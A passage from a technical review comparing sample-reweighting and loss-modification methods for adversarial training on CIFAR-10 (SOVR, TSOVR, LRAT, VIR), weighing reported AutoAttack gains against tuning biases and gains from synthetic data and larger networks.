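SOVR's lead of 1.4 points on the small network is several times the variation between training runs, and Kanai and colleagues found its advantage over standard AT statistically significant at the 5% level. Other differences are less certain. TSOVR's lead of 0.4 points over TRADES on the wide network is close to TRADES's own spread of 0.3 points. VIR-AT's results on the wide network and LRAT's results on both networks differ from standard AT's by less than the reported spreads.

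Repeating the training runs does not correct for choices made using the test images. Kanai and colleagues chose checkpoints for all methods by test accuracy under PGD. They also searched a grid of values for $M$ and λ, but describe no separate validation set for this search. Standard AT has neither setting, so the search could favour only SOVR.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If 25 equally good settings had measured scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would score about 0.6 points above the average, which is less than half of the 1.4-point gain. SOVR also matched or beat standard AT at every setting tested on that network, which a lucky choice would not explain. The improvement is probably real, but 1.4 points may overstate it.

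Gao and colleagues chose LRAT's constants by accuracy under PGD, which risks selecting the settings where that accuracy most overestimates robustness. Fakorede and colleagues set VIR's constants heuristically. They trained each network four times, so VIR's results reflect variation between training runs better than LRAT's do.

On CIFAR-10, multiplying cross-entropy by a weight has seldom beaten equal weights under AutoAttack. BiLAW's reported gain of 3.4 points is the main exception, and it comes from only 1,000 test images. The more dependable gains come from changing the loss, as SOVR does, or from weighting the KL term of TRADES, where a stronger penalty may explain much of the gain. A fairer test would tune standard AT and TRADES as much as the weighted method.

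### Larger gains from regularisation, data and network size

Kanai and colleagues also combined SOVR with other ways of improving robustness. Before each update, adversarial weight perturbation shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so that training favours solutions that tolerate such shifts. Another approach adds a million synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

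| Set-up | Standard AT | SOVR |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| Wide network (WRN-34-10) | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| WRN-34-10 with weight perturbation | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| WRN-28-10 with 1 million synthetic images | 59.3% | 60.9% |

SOVR adds between 1.0 and 1.6 points in each row, so it still helps when the baseline improves. But the differences between rows are much larger. Moving standard AT to the wide network adds 3.9 points, and weight perturbation adds another 3.1. With synthetic images, standard AT reaches 59.3% on a slightly shallower network. The training schedules also differ between rows, so these comparisons are approximate. The result with synthetic images is less certain than the others because standard AT varied by 0.9 points between runs.

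SOVR also improved self-ensemble adversarial training, which averages the network's parameters over the course of training, from 54.9% to 55.5%. TSOVR had the best result with weight perturbation, at 56.4%. For that network, $M$ was 100, so every image received the OVR loss, not just the hard ones.

Generated data also added more than weighting in the VIR experiments, about ten points compared with about one. With 20 million generated images and a WRN-28-10, Fakorede and colleagues found that VIR raised standard AT from 62.4% to 63.0% and TRADES from 63.0% to 64.3%. Without the extra images, standard AT had reached only 51.9% on their WRN-34-10.

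Public rankings support the same conclusion. RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack and welcomes adaptive attacks that might lower those scores. *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the RobustBench CIFAR-10 table, in which the top two models score 71.07% and 70.69%. Both use 50 million synthetic images and very large 70-layer networks. The first paper mainly contributes a better network design and the second better generated images, and neither relies on sample weights. GAIR-RST, the weighted method with a published score of 59.64%, is more than 11 points behind the leader.

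That table no longer reliably shows the best results. EV-AT, a method from Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), is listed at 75.22% under AutoAttack. It introduces two losses that encourage reliable uncertainty estimates and similar predictions on unaltered and attacked images. The order at the top of the leaderboard may have changed again, but none of these high scores comes from sample reweighting.
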